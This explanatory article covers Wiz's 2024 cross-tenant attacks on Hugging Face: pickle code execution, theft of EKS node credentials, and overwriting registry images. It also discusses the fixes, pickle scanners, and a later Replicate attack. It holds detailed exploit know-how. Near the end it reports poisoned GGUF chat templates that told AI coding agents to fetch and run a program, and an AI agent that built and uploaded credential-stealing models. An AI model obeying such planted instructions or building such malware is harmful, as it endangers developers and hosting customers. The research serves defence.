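# How Wiz researchers broke tenant isolation at Hugging Face in 2024

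## What Hugging Face hosts, and why a model file can run code

On 4 April 2024 the cloud security company Wiz published an account of two test attacks its researchers had carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In one, they uploaded a model and used it to obtain credentials for a system that also ran other customers' models. In the other, they uploaded an app and used it to reach a store of software images that also served other customers. Hugging Face had worked with Wiz on the repairs and published its own account the same day.

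The five researchers who signed Wiz's account were Sagi Tzadik, Shir Tamari, Nir Ohfeld, Ronen Shustin and Hillai Ben-Sasson. They look mainly for isolation flaws in cloud services, which let one customer of a shared service get at what belongs to another. By the time of publication, Hugging Face had started using Wiz's products, which it praises in its own post, so neither account is disinterested. Google completed its purchase of Wiz in March 2026 and says it will keep the Wiz brand (Google, 2026).

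### The services and what customers kept there

Hugging Face's website, the Hub, is the most popular place for sharing AI models. A model on the Hub is a folder containing the weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and a few small files that describe how to run them. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli counted 555,755 published model folders on 18 March 2024, about two weeks before Wiz's post (*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, 2024). Customers also keep private models, datasets and apps there, which only they and their colleagues are supposed to see. SC Media, citing Forbes, reported that 50,000 organisations, including Microsoft and Google, stored models and data with Hugging Face.

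Hugging Face stores these models and also runs them. Running a trained model on an input to get a prediction is called inference, and for large models it takes expensive hardware that many users don't own. Wiz looked at three services that run models for users.

The Inference API let people try a model without installing anything. A visitor typed a sentence into a box on the model's page, and Hugging Face loaded the model on its own servers and returned the answer to the page. The service was free, and users could also run their private models by supplying an access token, according to Hugging Face's 2024 guide *Run Inference on servers*. The API interested Wiz because anyone could upload their own model and have Hugging Face load it.

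Inference Endpoints is the paid version for companies that want to build a product on a model. The customer gets dedicated machines managed by Hugging Face and pays for the time the machines are running, according to a reply in the forum thread *Question about Hugging face inference API*. The product's page, *Machine Learning At Your Service*, lists Grammarly and Shopify among the users.

Spaces hosts whole apps, typically web demos of models. The user provides a Dockerfile, a text file that lists the steps for building the app and the command that starts it. Hugging Face follows those steps and then runs the app.

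The Inference API is now called HF Inference and has a smaller role. Since July 2025 it has mostly served models light enough to run on ordinary processors, such as BERT and GPT-2, according to Hugging Face's *HF Inference*. A visitor who tries a model on its page today may be using any of several providers, including HF Inference and many outside companies. HF Inference runs on top of Inference Endpoints, according to Hugging Face's *Inference Providers*.

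### How a pickle file runs code

After training, a model sits in a computer's memory as a collection of objects in Python, the programming language most AI developers use. To share the model, someone has to save those objects to a file. Python has a built-in format for this called pickle, and PyTorch, a very widely used library for building models, has long used it by default to save weights.

A model saved as a pickle file is stored as a sequence of instructions for rebuilding it. The program that loads the file carries out these instructions in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. If the saved object is a single sentence, the instructions put that text on the stack and then stop.

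Rebuilding more complicated objects means calling functions. Pickle stores a function's name but not its code, as Python's *pickle* documentation explains. So the format has an instruction (GLOBAL, or its newer form STACK_GLOBAL) that fetches the named function from the Python installation on the machine loading the file. Another instruction, REDUCE, takes a function and its arguments off the pile, calls the function, and puts the result back. A legitimate PyTorch file uses these two instructions to call a PyTorch function that reassembles tables of numbers.

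The format does not limit the pair to functions of that sort. A file can also name `exec`, a standard Python function that runs text as a program. A pickle file cannot carry functions of its own, but it can carry text, so an attacker can include a program as text and use `exec` to run it.

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the company's own guide to the problem, has a harmless demonstration. It starts with a pickle file that holds one sentence meant for a friend, and uses a tool called fickling to slip extra instructions in at the front. When the friend loads the file, this happens:

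1. The loader fetches `exec` and puts it on the pile.
2. It adds a piece of text, which is a one-line program that prints a message.
3. It calls `exec` on the text. The message appears on the friend's screen.
4. It puts the original sentence on the pile.
5. It stops and hands over the item on top, which is the sentence.

The friend gets exactly the data they expected. If the inserted line had printed nothing, they would have had no reason to suspect that anything else had happened. Similarly, a model can load and answer questions normally after inserted code has run. The code runs during loading, before anyone has asked the model a question, with whatever access the loading program has.

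Pickle is designed to work this way, so Python's developers have no bug to fix. Their documentation warns, "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust."

### Safetensors

Hugging Face responded with safetensors, a file format that contains no instructions. Nicolas Patry developed it, the first release came in September 2022, and the security firm Trail of Bits later audited it. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* describes the layout. The first eight bytes give the length of a header. The header is written in JSON, a plain text format for data, and describes the tensors, the tables of numbers that make up the weights. The numbers follow the header. A program loading the file reads the description and copies the numbers into memory, and the file contains no instruction that could make the program call a function. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page lists "no code execution risk"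 as the first feature. It also lists a 100-megabyte limit on the header, which stops a malformed file from filling up the memory.

Safetensors guarantees that loading a file won't run code, but the weights inside may still have been tampered with. Casey and colleagues point out that, unlike pickle, the format cannot hold a model's architecture (how its layers fit together) or the state of an unfinished training run, so developers who want to save those need another file or format. Old habits and old software also gave people reasons to stay with pickle.

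Casey and colleagues cloned the 4,023 most downloaded model folders and found 22,834 saved model files. They classed 59% of the files as using unsafe formats. That share includes 1,919 files in ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, and the study's ONNX attack works only if the victim is persuaded to run the hidden instruction or runs a script that does so. Counting only PyTorch's standard format and the other plainly pickle-based files gives about 8,600, or 38%, against 41% for safetensors. So by the spring of 2024 the safe format was slightly ahead among popular models, but pickle was still far too common for Hugging Face to drop without breaking much of other people's work.

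### Scan, label and run anyway

Hugging Face saw three choices: ban pickle files, do nothing, or look for a middle way. In an April 2024 post, it said it was taking the middle way "for now", and it did not rule out ending support for pickle files later.

The Hub scanned every uploaded file with ClamAV, an ordinary antivirus program. ClamAV does not catch pickle attacks, so the Hub also ran its own scanner on pickle files. This scanner read a file's instructions without running them, listed every function the file would import, and displayed the list next to the file. Functions like `exec` got a red label, and less suspicious ones got yellow, orange or grey. Hugging Face described its lists of safe and unsafe functions as best-effort and left the final judgement to users.

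A label of this kind shows that a file will run something, but not what it will run. Casey and colleagues found files that opened a connection to an outside machine and gave whoever controlled that machine a command line on the victim's computer. When they checked one of these files on the Hub, the label listed only its use of `exec`. Deliberately malicious files were rare, with 14 among the 12,973 in the study. Nine of those opened a connection of this kind. Of the other five, three opened a web browser and printed a message, one listed a folder's contents, and one just printed a word.

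Even a crude warning helps people decide whether to download a model, but it did not protect Hugging Face's own servers. Wiz found that if a user uploaded a pickle model and asked the Inference API for a prediction, the service loaded the file "even when deemed dangerous". Hugging Face was in effect running strangers' programs on its machines, including some that its own scanner had flagged.

Running strangers' code can be reasonable, and cloud companies do it routinely. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* says a determined attacker can get around scanning, but adds that the attacker's code runs in an environment the attacker doesn't know, where isolation, firewalls and tight privileges may limit the damage. Once Hugging Face had decided to load the files, the safety of its other customers depended on those barriers.

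### Two customers on one machine

Suppose a bank and a student each keep a private model with a hosting company, which runs both models on the same computer. The bank and the student are tenants, customers whose work runs on shared infrastructure. Tenant isolation is the set of barriers that keeps the student's code away from the bank's data and programs.

Each model runs in a container, which is a program packaged with the files it needs and isolated from other programs on the machine. The package used to start a container is called an image. Hugging Face stores its images in a container registry, and machines download them from there to start containers.

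The company has thousands of containers and needs software to decide where each one runs. Kubernetes is a common choice. In Kubernetes, a pod is one or more containers that run together, a node is a machine that runs pods, and a cluster is a set of nodes managed as one. In this example, the bank's model and the student's model are in separate pods on the same node. The company shares nodes this way to save money.

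Inside its container, the student's program can access little beyond its own files, but it shares a kernel with the bank's program. The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls the memory, the disks and the network, and it enforces the rules that keep containers separate. If the student's code exploits a flaw in the kernel, or a careless setting that exposes part of the host machine, it may be able to get out of its container and onto the node, which security people call a container escape. From there it can reach the bank's container.

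A virtual machine provides stronger isolation than a container. It acts like a complete computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor divides the physical machine among several of them. If the bank and the student each had one, a student who took over the kernel would still be confined to a virtual machine containing only their own model, and would also need a flaw in the hypervisor to get any further. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* guide says that containers "offer a weaker isolation boundary than virtual machines". For untrusted code it recommends sandboxing, which means running each pod in a virtual machine or on a substitute kernel that stands between the program and the real one. But some software runs more slowly in a sandbox, or doesn't run at all.

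Tenants share more than the kernel. Unless the company blocks it, every pod in a Kubernetes cluster can send network traffic to every other pod. Each node also runs an agent, the kubelet, which has its own permissions in the cluster. If the student's code gets those permissions, it can make requests as the node without breaking the kernel. And if the registry doesn't check who is uploading, the student could replace the bank's image with a doctored one and wait for a machine to download it.

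Giving the bank its own node provides only limited protection. Kubernetes' guide warns that a skilled attacker could use the kubelet's permissions to move from one node to others in the same cluster. For customers who need more separation, it suggests a separate cluster for each, which costs more and takes the company more work to maintain.

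## The two attacks, step by step

Wiz wanted to know which of these barriers Hugging Face had in place and whether they would stop a customer trying to get past them.

### A command line inside the Inference API

The researchers began with GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It already came with the files Hugging Face needed to run it, so they only had to change what happened when it loaded. Their version opened a reverse shell, a connection back to the attacker's machine that gives the attacker a command line. They uploaded it as a private model, and the shell opened when they requested a prediction through the Inference API. The only barrier up to this point was Hugging Face's scanner, which labelled dangerous files but didn't block them.

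Reopening the shell for every command was a nuisance, so Wiz made a second version of the model. It altered a couple of functions in the Hugging Face code that handles a model's answers. Ordinary questions still got ordinary GPT-2 answers, but if the researchers used a keyword they had chosen, the server ran their message as a command and returned the output in place of the answer. This version didn't need an outgoing connection, so a firewall that blocked such connections would not have stopped it.

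The code ran as root, the account with full control of a system, according to *BlackHat 2024 Day 1 Recap* (Laliberte and Nachreiner, 2024), a podcast episode about a talk Wiz gave that August. But it was root only inside one container, which had few permissions, so at this stage the researchers could do what they liked with their own model and very little else.

### From the pod to the node

The researchers soon worked out that they were in a pod on EKS, Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes. They had run into EKS so often in earlier research that they kept a list of its common weak settings, which included the metadata service.

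Programs on a machine rented from Amazon often need to use other Amazon services, for instance to download a container image. The machine's owner can give them access by attaching a role, which is a named set of permissions, to the machine. This avoids storing a permanent password there, which a thief could copy and use for years. A program that needs the role's permissions sends a request to the metadata service, at a fixed network address, and gets back temporary credentials. Amazon replaces these automatically and has new ones ready at least five minutes before the old ones expire, according to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*. An attacker who copies the credentials can use them from another computer until they expire.

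The metadata service gives the role's credentials to any program on the machine whose request reaches it. On a Kubernetes node, that can include a stranger's model running in a pod. Amazon lets the owner keep the model out by capping the number of network hops that a response from the service may travel, since a pod is one hop further away than a program running directly on the node. SCHUTZWERK's *Breaking Namespace Isolation on EKS via AWS Authentication Design* (2026) reports that EKS's managed node groups have a default cap of two, which is enough to reach a pod. Wiz's request from its pod went through, and the researchers obtained the node's credentials.

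These credentials were useful even outside Kubernetes. By default, a node's role can download every container image in the company's Amazon account and list its machines, according to Datadog Security Labs' *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials*. But Wiz wanted the Kubernetes cluster itself to accept it as a node, and EKS lets a program use the node's credentials for that too. As SCHUTZWERK explains, the program uses the credentials to sign a request asking Amazon whose they are. It then gives the signed request to the cluster as a token, a piece of data that proves identity. The cluster forwards the request to Amazon, which replies with the name of the node's role. The cluster looks the role up in a table, finds that it belongs to a node, and from then on treats the program as that node.

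In an ordinary Kubernetes cluster, a node authenticates with a certificate or token stored in protected files that containers can't normally read. Amazon's design replaces those files with credentials that a pod may be able to get just by requesting them.

The researchers still needed the cluster's name, which the signed request has to include. They made a few guesses based on the name of the role, but all of them failed. Then they noticed that the role could list machines, and that a tag on the nodes contained the cluster's name. This permission is also a default. AWS's standard policy for nodes, *AmazonEKSWorkerNodePolicy*, includes it and doesn't restrict which machines a node may look up, so the name offered little protection. Once they had the name, the researchers made a valid token with the role of a node.

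*Privilege escalation in AWS Elastic Kubernetes Service* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2023) had described the same route a year before Wiz's post, and Wiz had already used it as a puzzle in a public hacking game. Wiz calls the setting that allows it a fairly common misconfiguration or insecure default. SCHUTZWERK reported the behaviour to Amazon before publishing, and Amazon replied that it was intended. Hugging Face had more reason than most to change the setting, because it invited strangers to run code in its pods.

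### What a node may read

The researchers used the new token to list all the pods in the cluster, then looked up their own pod and read its secrets. A Kubernetes secret is a stored item, such as a password or key, that the cluster supplies to a pod.

The kubelet, the agent on each node, has to fetch secrets such as passwords before it can start a pod that needs them. It doesn't need the secrets of pods on other nodes, but early versions of Kubernetes let it read those too. In *Scoped Kubelet API Access*, the engineer Jordan Liggitt pointed out that in version 1.6, anyone who took over a single node could read every secret in the cluster. Liggitt proposed letting a node read a secret only if a pod on that node uses it. Kubernetes adopted this rule and describes it in *Using Node Authorization*.

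When Wiz ran its test, Kubernetes let one node's token list every pod in the cluster. Since version 1.32, released in December 2024, Kubernetes by default lets a node read only the pods assigned to it, so the same token would now return a much shorter list.

Assuming Hugging Face's cluster followed the standard rule, the node's role let Wiz read only the secrets of pods on that node. To get further, an attacker would need one of those secrets to be useful elsewhere.

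In the earlier example of the bank and the student, the student can use the node's token to read the bank's secrets only if their pods are on the same node. But suppose Hugging Face gives every pod the same password to the storage system that holds all the models. The student can then use the password in their own pod to open the bank's model, wherever the bank's pod is running. Kubernetes limits which secrets a node can read, but it doesn't control what a password gives access to in another system. To prevent this, each tenant needs a separate password that works only for that tenant's files.

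Trinh and Nguyen found another way to get beyond the node. A pod's programs make requests to the cluster under an identity called a service account, and a node can request credentials for the service accounts of its own pods. On a test cluster, Trinh and Nguyen put a weak pod and a powerful one on the same node. Starting from the weak pod, they obtained the node's token, used it to request the powerful pod's credentials, and got full control of the cluster. They had given the second pod its powers for the demonstration, so the test doesn't show how often real clusters are this exposed. They argue that most companies ignore which pods run on which node, so untrusted pods often end up next to sensitive ones.

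Wiz doesn't say whether it used either method. It says the secrets proved that lateral movement within the cluster was possible, but doesn't identify them or say what they gave access to.

### Spaces: running an app and building one

In a Dockerfile, RUN executes a command while Hugging Face is building the image, typically to install software. CMD names the program to run when the container starts. Both let the user run code on Hugging Face's machines, but in very different environments.

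Wiz tried CMD first. Its code ran, but after exploring for a while, the researchers found the running app's environment "quite restrictive and isolated" and did not break out of it.

So they moved their code to a RUN instruction, and it ran during the build instead. They listed the machine's network connections and found one to a container registry inside Hugging Face's network. A build has to save its result somewhere, and this one was sending its layers to that registry. (An image consists of layers, each holding the files that one build step added or changed.)

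The registry also held other customers' images. Wiz found that its build could download all of them and upload replacements. Downloading alone would be a serious leak, since an image contains the app's code and sometimes passwords that a developer left in it.

Hugging Face couldn't have just cut the connection, because the build needed it to save its own image. But there was no check on which images a particular build could read or replace. Wiz blames "insufficient scoping" and recommends authentication even for internal registries. It's unclear from this whether the registry required no password or accepted one that gave too much access.

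### How an overwritten image would reach a victim

Suppose the bank has a private Space that summarises loan applications for its staff, and the student wants to read the applications. The student creates their own Space with a RUN instruction that connects to the registry during the build. They download the bank's image and add one layer containing a small program that copies each application to an outside server. Then they upload the result under the original image's name.

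At first nothing happens, because the bank's app is still running from the old image. Some days later the app restarts, perhaps on a different machine. That machine has no copy of the image, so it requests one from the registry by name and gets the student's version. The app starts and writes its summaries as usual. The student now receives every application the bank's staff submit and any passwords Hugging Face passes to the app when it starts.

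The bank would have trouble finding the cause, because its code and Dockerfile are unchanged and only the stored image is different. If the developers rebuilt the app, they would probably replace the doctored image with a clean one without learning about the theft. This is a supply-chain attack. The bank never dealt with the student, but it ran the student's code because the code came from Hugging Face.

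The attack would fail if the machine asked for the image by its digest, a fingerprint calculated from the image's contents, because the student's version would have a different digest. Wiz doesn't describe how Spaces fetched its images, so the example only illustrates what write access to a registry makes possible. Wiz didn't try it on a customer.

### How far Wiz got

The evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

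| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Code from the model ran in a pod | Wiz describes the method and shows the result |
| Wiz obtained the node's role and listed the cluster's pods | Wiz describes the method and shows the result |
| Wiz read its own pod's secrets | Wiz reports it but does not identify the secrets |
| Wiz reached other customers' data | Wiz later said so but published no steps |
| Code ran during a Spaces build | Wiz describes the method and shows the Dockerfile |
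| Wiz could read and overwrite other customers' images | Wiz reports it but gives no example |
| An overwritten image reached a customer | Inference: Wiz does not say it tried |

The table doesn't include a container escape, although Wiz says in its introduction that the researchers used "container escape techniques to break out from our tenant". The technical part of the post describes no escape onto the node. The researchers' code stayed inside its container and obtained the node's identity over the network.

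The distinction matters when choosing a defence, because putting each pod in its own virtual machine protects the node's kernel, but the pod can still request the node's credentials unless something blocks the request. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, said in TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) that containers are not a secure enough barrier between tenants. He may well be right, given how many kernel flaws are found, but the attack on the Inference API is poor evidence for that claim. His other complaint, that container services are prone to misconfiguration, fits the attack much better.

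It is harder to tell whether Wiz actually reached other customers' models. The April 2024 post says only that Wiz "could gain cross-tenant access" to them. Press reports from the time of the disclosure also describe only what was possible. CTech's *Wiz uncovers security flaws at AI-as-a-Service platform Hugging Face* says the flaws "could have allowed" attackers to access millions of private models and apps. The Information, drawing on Luttwak and Wiz's head of research, Shir Tamari, reported that the researchers had the ability to access and edit customers' private models.

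The entry in Wiz's own database of security incidents goes further, saying the researchers did "achieve cross-tenant access to other customers' models, spaces and datasets". But the summary at the top of the same entry says a malicious model "could have" gained such access.

By August, when two of the researchers spoke at Black Hat, a large security conference in Las Vegas, they had mostly dropped the caution. In the abstract for *Isolation or Hallucination?*, Ben-Sasson and Tzadik (2024) say they gained access to customers' private models, datasets "and even user prompts". Ben-Sasson told TechTarget, "We accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts". SiliconANGLE's *Defense leads in race to secure AI* (2024) quotes a softer version from the same week, in which the researchers "were able to get access to" millions of public and private models.

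These remarks cover Hugging Face together with two other providers, Replicate and SAP, so we can't tell from them how many of the millions were Hugging Face's. Some kinds of data may also have come from only some of the providers. In Laliberte and Nachreiner's retelling of the talk, the user prompts came from Replicate. Their account is also the only one that gives the extent of the access at Hugging Face alone, which they describe as read and write access to all its public and private models. But their account is second-hand, and they describe it as a high-level view.

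Some of the disagreement may be about what "access" means. As security people usually use the word, a researcher with a password that opens a million private models has access to all of them, even without opening any. Careful researchers often stop there, or open only a file they planted in a second account of their own. If Wiz did that, "could gain" and "accessed" might describe the same event. Ben-Sasson and Tzadik (2025) returned to the milder wording in *The Problem with AI Cloud*, saying they had shown how attackers "can compromise" millions of artifacts.

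In its account, Hugging Face confirms that Wiz ran arbitrary code and found "shortcomings of our sandboxed compute environments", but doesn't mention the registry or say whether Wiz reached any customer's data.

Wiz probably held credentials that gave access to other customers' models. Ben-Sasson made the claim publicly and by name, and Wiz had little to gain from inventing a breach at a company that was by then using its products. But Wiz published no method for getting from the secrets to the models, which is the step that matters most to customers. An outsider can't check how many models were accessible, or whether anyone opened one.

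Wiz has claimed less about tampering. Its post says it was possible to overwrite the images in the registry, and its incident database calls a supply-chain attack through them theoretical. Overwriting a real customer's image could have broken that customer's app, so one would hope for restraint. Even the Black Hat abstract, which says outright that the researchers reached private data, says only that they "could backdoor popular models".

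## What was fixed, and what became of pickle files

Wiz recommended a fix for each attack. For the Inference API, it advised blocking pods' access to the metadata service. For Spaces, it advised checking who connects to the internal registry and limiting what they can reach. Hugging Face announced that it had solved the problems, but didn't say whether it had followed this advice.

### One hop or two

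In version 2 of Amazon's metadata service, a program must first request a session token, then include that token in its request for credentials. The machine's owner can set a limit of 1 to 64 network hops for the reply that carries the token, according to AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*.

If the hop limit is 1, a program running directly on the node gets its token, but the reply expires before it reaches a pod, which is a second hop away. Without a token, the pod can't get the credentials. If the limit is 2, the reply arrives and the pod can request them.

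The limit applies only to the reply that carries the token. Version 1 of the service doesn't use tokens, so if the owner still allows version 1, a pod can get the credentials however low the limit is. Convox's *imds_http_hop_limit*, a guide to a setting in the company's deployment software, warns about this. Datadog Security Labs warns about the opposite mistake, requiring version 2 but leaving the limit at 2. The owner has to change both settings.

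Even then, some pods can reach the metadata service. Kubernetes lets an owner attach a pod directly to the node's network, which puts the pod only one hop away from the service. AWS says these pods always have access to it, so a hosting company must never run a customer's code in one. As a second layer of defence, Datadog suggests a Kubernetes network policy that stops pods from sending traffic to the service.

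Amazon had deliberately chosen a limit of 2 for EKS. *Amazon EKS now supports EC2 Instance Metadata Service v2* (AWS, 2020) explains that a limit of 1 was incompatible with containers on Kubernetes, some of which used the service for ordinary purposes. Lowering the limit can still break tools. In *AWS EKS vulnerability* (2026), the blogger wcarlsen found that one tool could no longer look up its network, and another couldn't download container images until it had its own role. Amazon now offers Pod Identity, which gives each pod credentials for its own role, so pods have less need to use the node's.

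Amazon's current defaults depend on how the owner creates the nodes. AWS's *Upgrade from Amazon Linux 2 to Amazon Linux 2023* gives the defaults for managed node groups, and *EKS Auto Mode data plane* covers a newer option in which Amazon runs the nodes itself.

| How the owner creates the nodes | Version 2 compulsory by default? | Default hop limit |
|---|---|---|
| Managed node group on Amazon Linux 2023, no launch template (a saved set of machine settings) | Yes | 1 |
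| Managed node group on Amazon Linux 2023, with a custom system image in a launch template | Yes | 2 |
| EKS Auto Mode | Yes, and the owner can't change it | 1, and the owner can't change it |

The default hop limit of 2 that SCHUTZWERK describes therefore applies only to some managed node groups. Other companies' software can also override Amazon's settings. By default, Convox sets the hop limit to 3 and allows version 1 of the instance metadata service.

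Auto Mode would have made Wiz's attack harder in another way. Wiz learned the cluster's name by listing the company's machines, which Auto Mode's nodes no longer need permission to do.

If Hugging Face had set the limit to 1 and required version 2, Wiz's model would still have run its code in the pod. But the researchers would have needed another way to get the node's identity, such as a flaw in the kernel.

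### Who can write to the registry

The registry has to check which customer a build belongs to and which images that customer may read or replace. A password alone wouldn't have been enough, because if every build logged in with the same one, the student in the earlier example could still overwrite the bank's image.

Hugging Face could do this by giving each build its own temporary credential. The student's credential would let the build download the public images it starts from and upload the student's own app. The code in the student's Dockerfile runs in the same environment, so it might be able to steal the credential, but it could only use it to damage the student's app. The registry would reject any request made with that credential for the bank's image.

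Machines that run finished apps only need to download images. While building Auto Mode, Amazon created a registry policy for nodes that allows only downloads. An attacker who took over a node with this policy might be able to copy other customers' images but couldn't replace them.

### What Hugging Face said

In its April 2024 post, Hugging Face said it had "resolved all issues related to the exploit". Among its measures against pickle attacks, it said it had needed to "significantly segment" the parts of its system where models run and make them more secure. Segmenting a system means dividing it so that someone who breaks into one part can't easily reach the rest.

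The post gives no further detail about the repairs, such as whether Hugging Face blocked the metadata service, gave customers separate machines or clusters, or changed the registry's permissions. The segmentation may have begun before Wiz's test. Hugging Face also doesn't say whether it replaced the secrets Wiz had read or checked if anyone else had used the same route. A company has good reasons not to publish details of its defences, but customers with private models had to take Hugging Face's word that they were safe.

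When the two companies announced the fixes, Wiz said Hugging Face had strengthened the platform. It also said that Hugging Face's annual penetration test, a simulated attack to find weaknesses, was still under way and would check whether the fixes were sufficient.

Wiz was vouching for a customer, as Hugging Face had bought two of its products, one that looks for known software flaws and another that checks cloud settings. The second suits the metadata problem because a program can easily detect a hop limit that is too high and raise an alarm. Hugging Face had also built its own software on top of Wiz's tools to repair some problems automatically, especially in Spaces.

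### Should Hugging Face have banned pickle?

Hugging Face gave two main reasons for its middle way between banning pickle files and doing nothing about them. Many people used pickle for tests or other low-risk work and found it easier than the alternative, and a ban would have disrupted the community.

The company called this choice a burden on its engineers and complained that it was carrying most of that burden alone. It said that large technology and security firms, and the developers of the open-source software that AI projects depend on, had been "largely silent on contributing to solutions". The complaint seems a little unfair, because in the same post the company credits Microsoft with helping to build its pickle scanner. The security firm JFrog has since begun working with Hugging Face on scanning models, and *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) lists five scanners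 in use on the Hub, including JFrog's.

The best argument for a ban is that a warning helps only if somebody reads it and acts on it, and programs can download models without anyone looking at the web page. In May 2026, the researcher Hala Ali reported in *Malicious ML Model Report* that a pickle model collected information from the computer that loaded it and connected to outside servers. Ali wrote that Hugging Face had flagged the model as unsafe, but anyone could still download it. Safetensors had been available for more than three years by then.

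But banning pickle files would have broken a lot of working software. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle files, as were more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel. Converting a model can cause compatibility problems, and an abandoned model may have no one to convert it. Some users would presumably have moved their pickle files to sites that don't scan them.

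A ban also wouldn't have protected Spaces, where users run their own code by design.

Another compromise, which Hugging Face didn't discuss, was to keep hosting pickle files but refuse to load them on its shared servers. That would have blocked the route Wiz took into the Inference API while still letting people use the files on their own computers. Visitors would have lost the ability to try many models in the browser, but this seems better than either banning pickle files entirely or running files that the company's own scanner had marked as dangerous.

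The post ended with a warning that pickle "may be unsupported in the near future". Nicolas Patry, the creator of safetensors, had asked for the warning to be added. More than two years later, the Hub still accepts pickle files.

### How much pickle is left

Kellas and colleagues tracked model folders on the Hub with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained a pickle file. Many of these also contained a safetensors copy, so users could choose either format. The folders with only pickle files accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month.

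*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined only new models. It found pickle files in 929 of 10,023 popular folders created between July 2025 and June 2026, or 9.3%. The earlier figure of 45% includes old models, so the two figures don't show that pickle's share fell that far in a year. They do suggest that most developers who publish a popular model today use another format, while many old pickle files remain in use. Even among the new models, one pickle file from OpenAI was downloaded 7.2 million times a month.

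### Safer loading

PyTorch made these remaining files less dangerous in version 2.6, when its standard loader began by default to reject any pickle file that references a function outside a short permitted list. A file that references `exec` now fails before it can run anything. PyTorch had offered this mode since version 1.13, but users had to turn it on themselves.

PyTorch's list of permitted functions is too short for some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues could analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular folders that had only pickle files. In 219 of those 1,426, or 15.4%, at least one model needed a function that PyTorch doesn't permit. Users who want such a model can turn the protection off, and some libraries do it for them. Flair, a library for processing text, does so because its own models won't load otherwise.

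PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate list of allowed functions for each library. It reads the library's source code to work out which functions a genuine model needs, and blocks all others while the file loads. In tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones, while PyTorch's loader loaded 22% fewer. Most of the harmless models that PickleBall failed to load came from YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. The results are impressive, but failing to load one harmless model in five still gives people a reason to switch the tool off.

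### Better scanners

Scanners avoid this problem because they examine a file before anyone loads it and don't affect harmless models, but they can miss attacks. Pradhan and colleagues devised three new ways to hide malicious code in a pickle file and tested them on ten scanners and four model-hosting sites. One got past the scanners 63% of the time. It also got past PyTorch's safer loader, so the loader doesn't guarantee safety either. The team's proposed repairs improved the loader's score by 19% on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms.

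False alarms matter because malicious files are so rare. Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan, one of the scanners Hugging Face uses, on 706 harmless files, and it flagged 177 of them (25%). Most of these files had no scan result on the Hub, so the rate may differ for pickle files in general. Casey and colleagues studied nearly 13,000 files, of which 14 were malicious. At a 25% false alarm rate, someone checking the alerts would have to go through more than 3,000 false alarms to find those 14, and would probably start ignoring the alerts long before the end.

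DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, follows a file's instructions one by one without carrying out the dangerous ones, then tries to determine whether each suspicious function has a legitimate purpose there. On 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, the files in Casey and colleagues' study would produce about 90 false alarms, which a small team could check by hand.

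However, the researchers assembled the test set themselves and included attacks they had discovered while studying other scanners' weaknesses. A malicious file written by an attacker who has studied DITTO has a much better chance of getting past it than those 92 files did.

### Code outside the weights

These loaders and scanners only deal with pickle, so they would be unnecessary if every model on the Hub switched to safetensors. But people could still download malicious models. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that safer formats don't protect the programs that use them from ordinary attacks.

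In November 2026, the research group malspark reported five malicious models in GGUF, another format that stores weights without pickle. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The attackers had tampered with the chat template, a small script, stored in the model file, that prepares each prompt. Three of the models told AI coding agents to download and run a program.

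JFrog reported a more direct attack the same week. On 24 November, someone published a fake version of Llama, Meta's language model, on the Hub. Its folder contained Python files that stole passwords and keys, and a settings file that listed them as code for the loading software to run. Developers normally use this feature when a model needs code that the standard libraries don't include. The code runs only if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`, and it runs before the software reads any weights.

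The fake model also carried the malicious code in two pickle files, which PyTorch's safer loader would have blocked. Five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it because there was no pickle file to scan, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Adding a clean safetensors file would have made the model look more convincing without making it any safer.

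JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built and uploaded the models, though it couldn't identify the person directing it. The agent had tested the first one on its own machine and published its own keys by mistake. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's folders the same day, and JFrog found no sign of any other victim. The second model's code looked for database settings and for stored models in places that seem to match one model-hosting platform. Its author apparently hoped that a hosting company would load it.

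## The same barriers in later cases

In the same research project, Wiz tested two other companies that ran other people's models on shared machines, Replicate and SAP. It reported its findings to both in January 2024, before it had published anything about Hugging Face, so neither could have learned from that case.

### Replicate's shared queue

Replicate runs models for its customers, who package each one as a container image with a tool called Cog and upload it. An image can hold any program, so Wiz didn't need pickle. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the researchers uploaded an image containing their own code, interacted with it through Replicate's website, and could then run commands as root inside the container. They published the attack in May 2024.

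Their pod had few privileges and no service account, so they couldn't easily break out onto the node or make requests to the cluster. But containers in the same pod share a network, and another container in theirs had an open connection to Redis, a program that keeps data in memory. Replicate used Redis to queue customers' requests. The traffic was unencrypted, and the researchers' container was allowed to capture it.

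Redis demanded a password, which they couldn't find. So they slipped their own commands into the neighbour's connection, which had already logged in.

A single queue served many customers. Each entry included the customer's prompt and a web address to notify when the prediction was ready. To show that they could reach another customer's request, the researchers targeted one from a second account of their own. Their script took the request out of the queue, replaced the address with that of a server they controlled, and put the request back. The server received the prompt and the model's answer, and the researchers showed that it could also change the answer.

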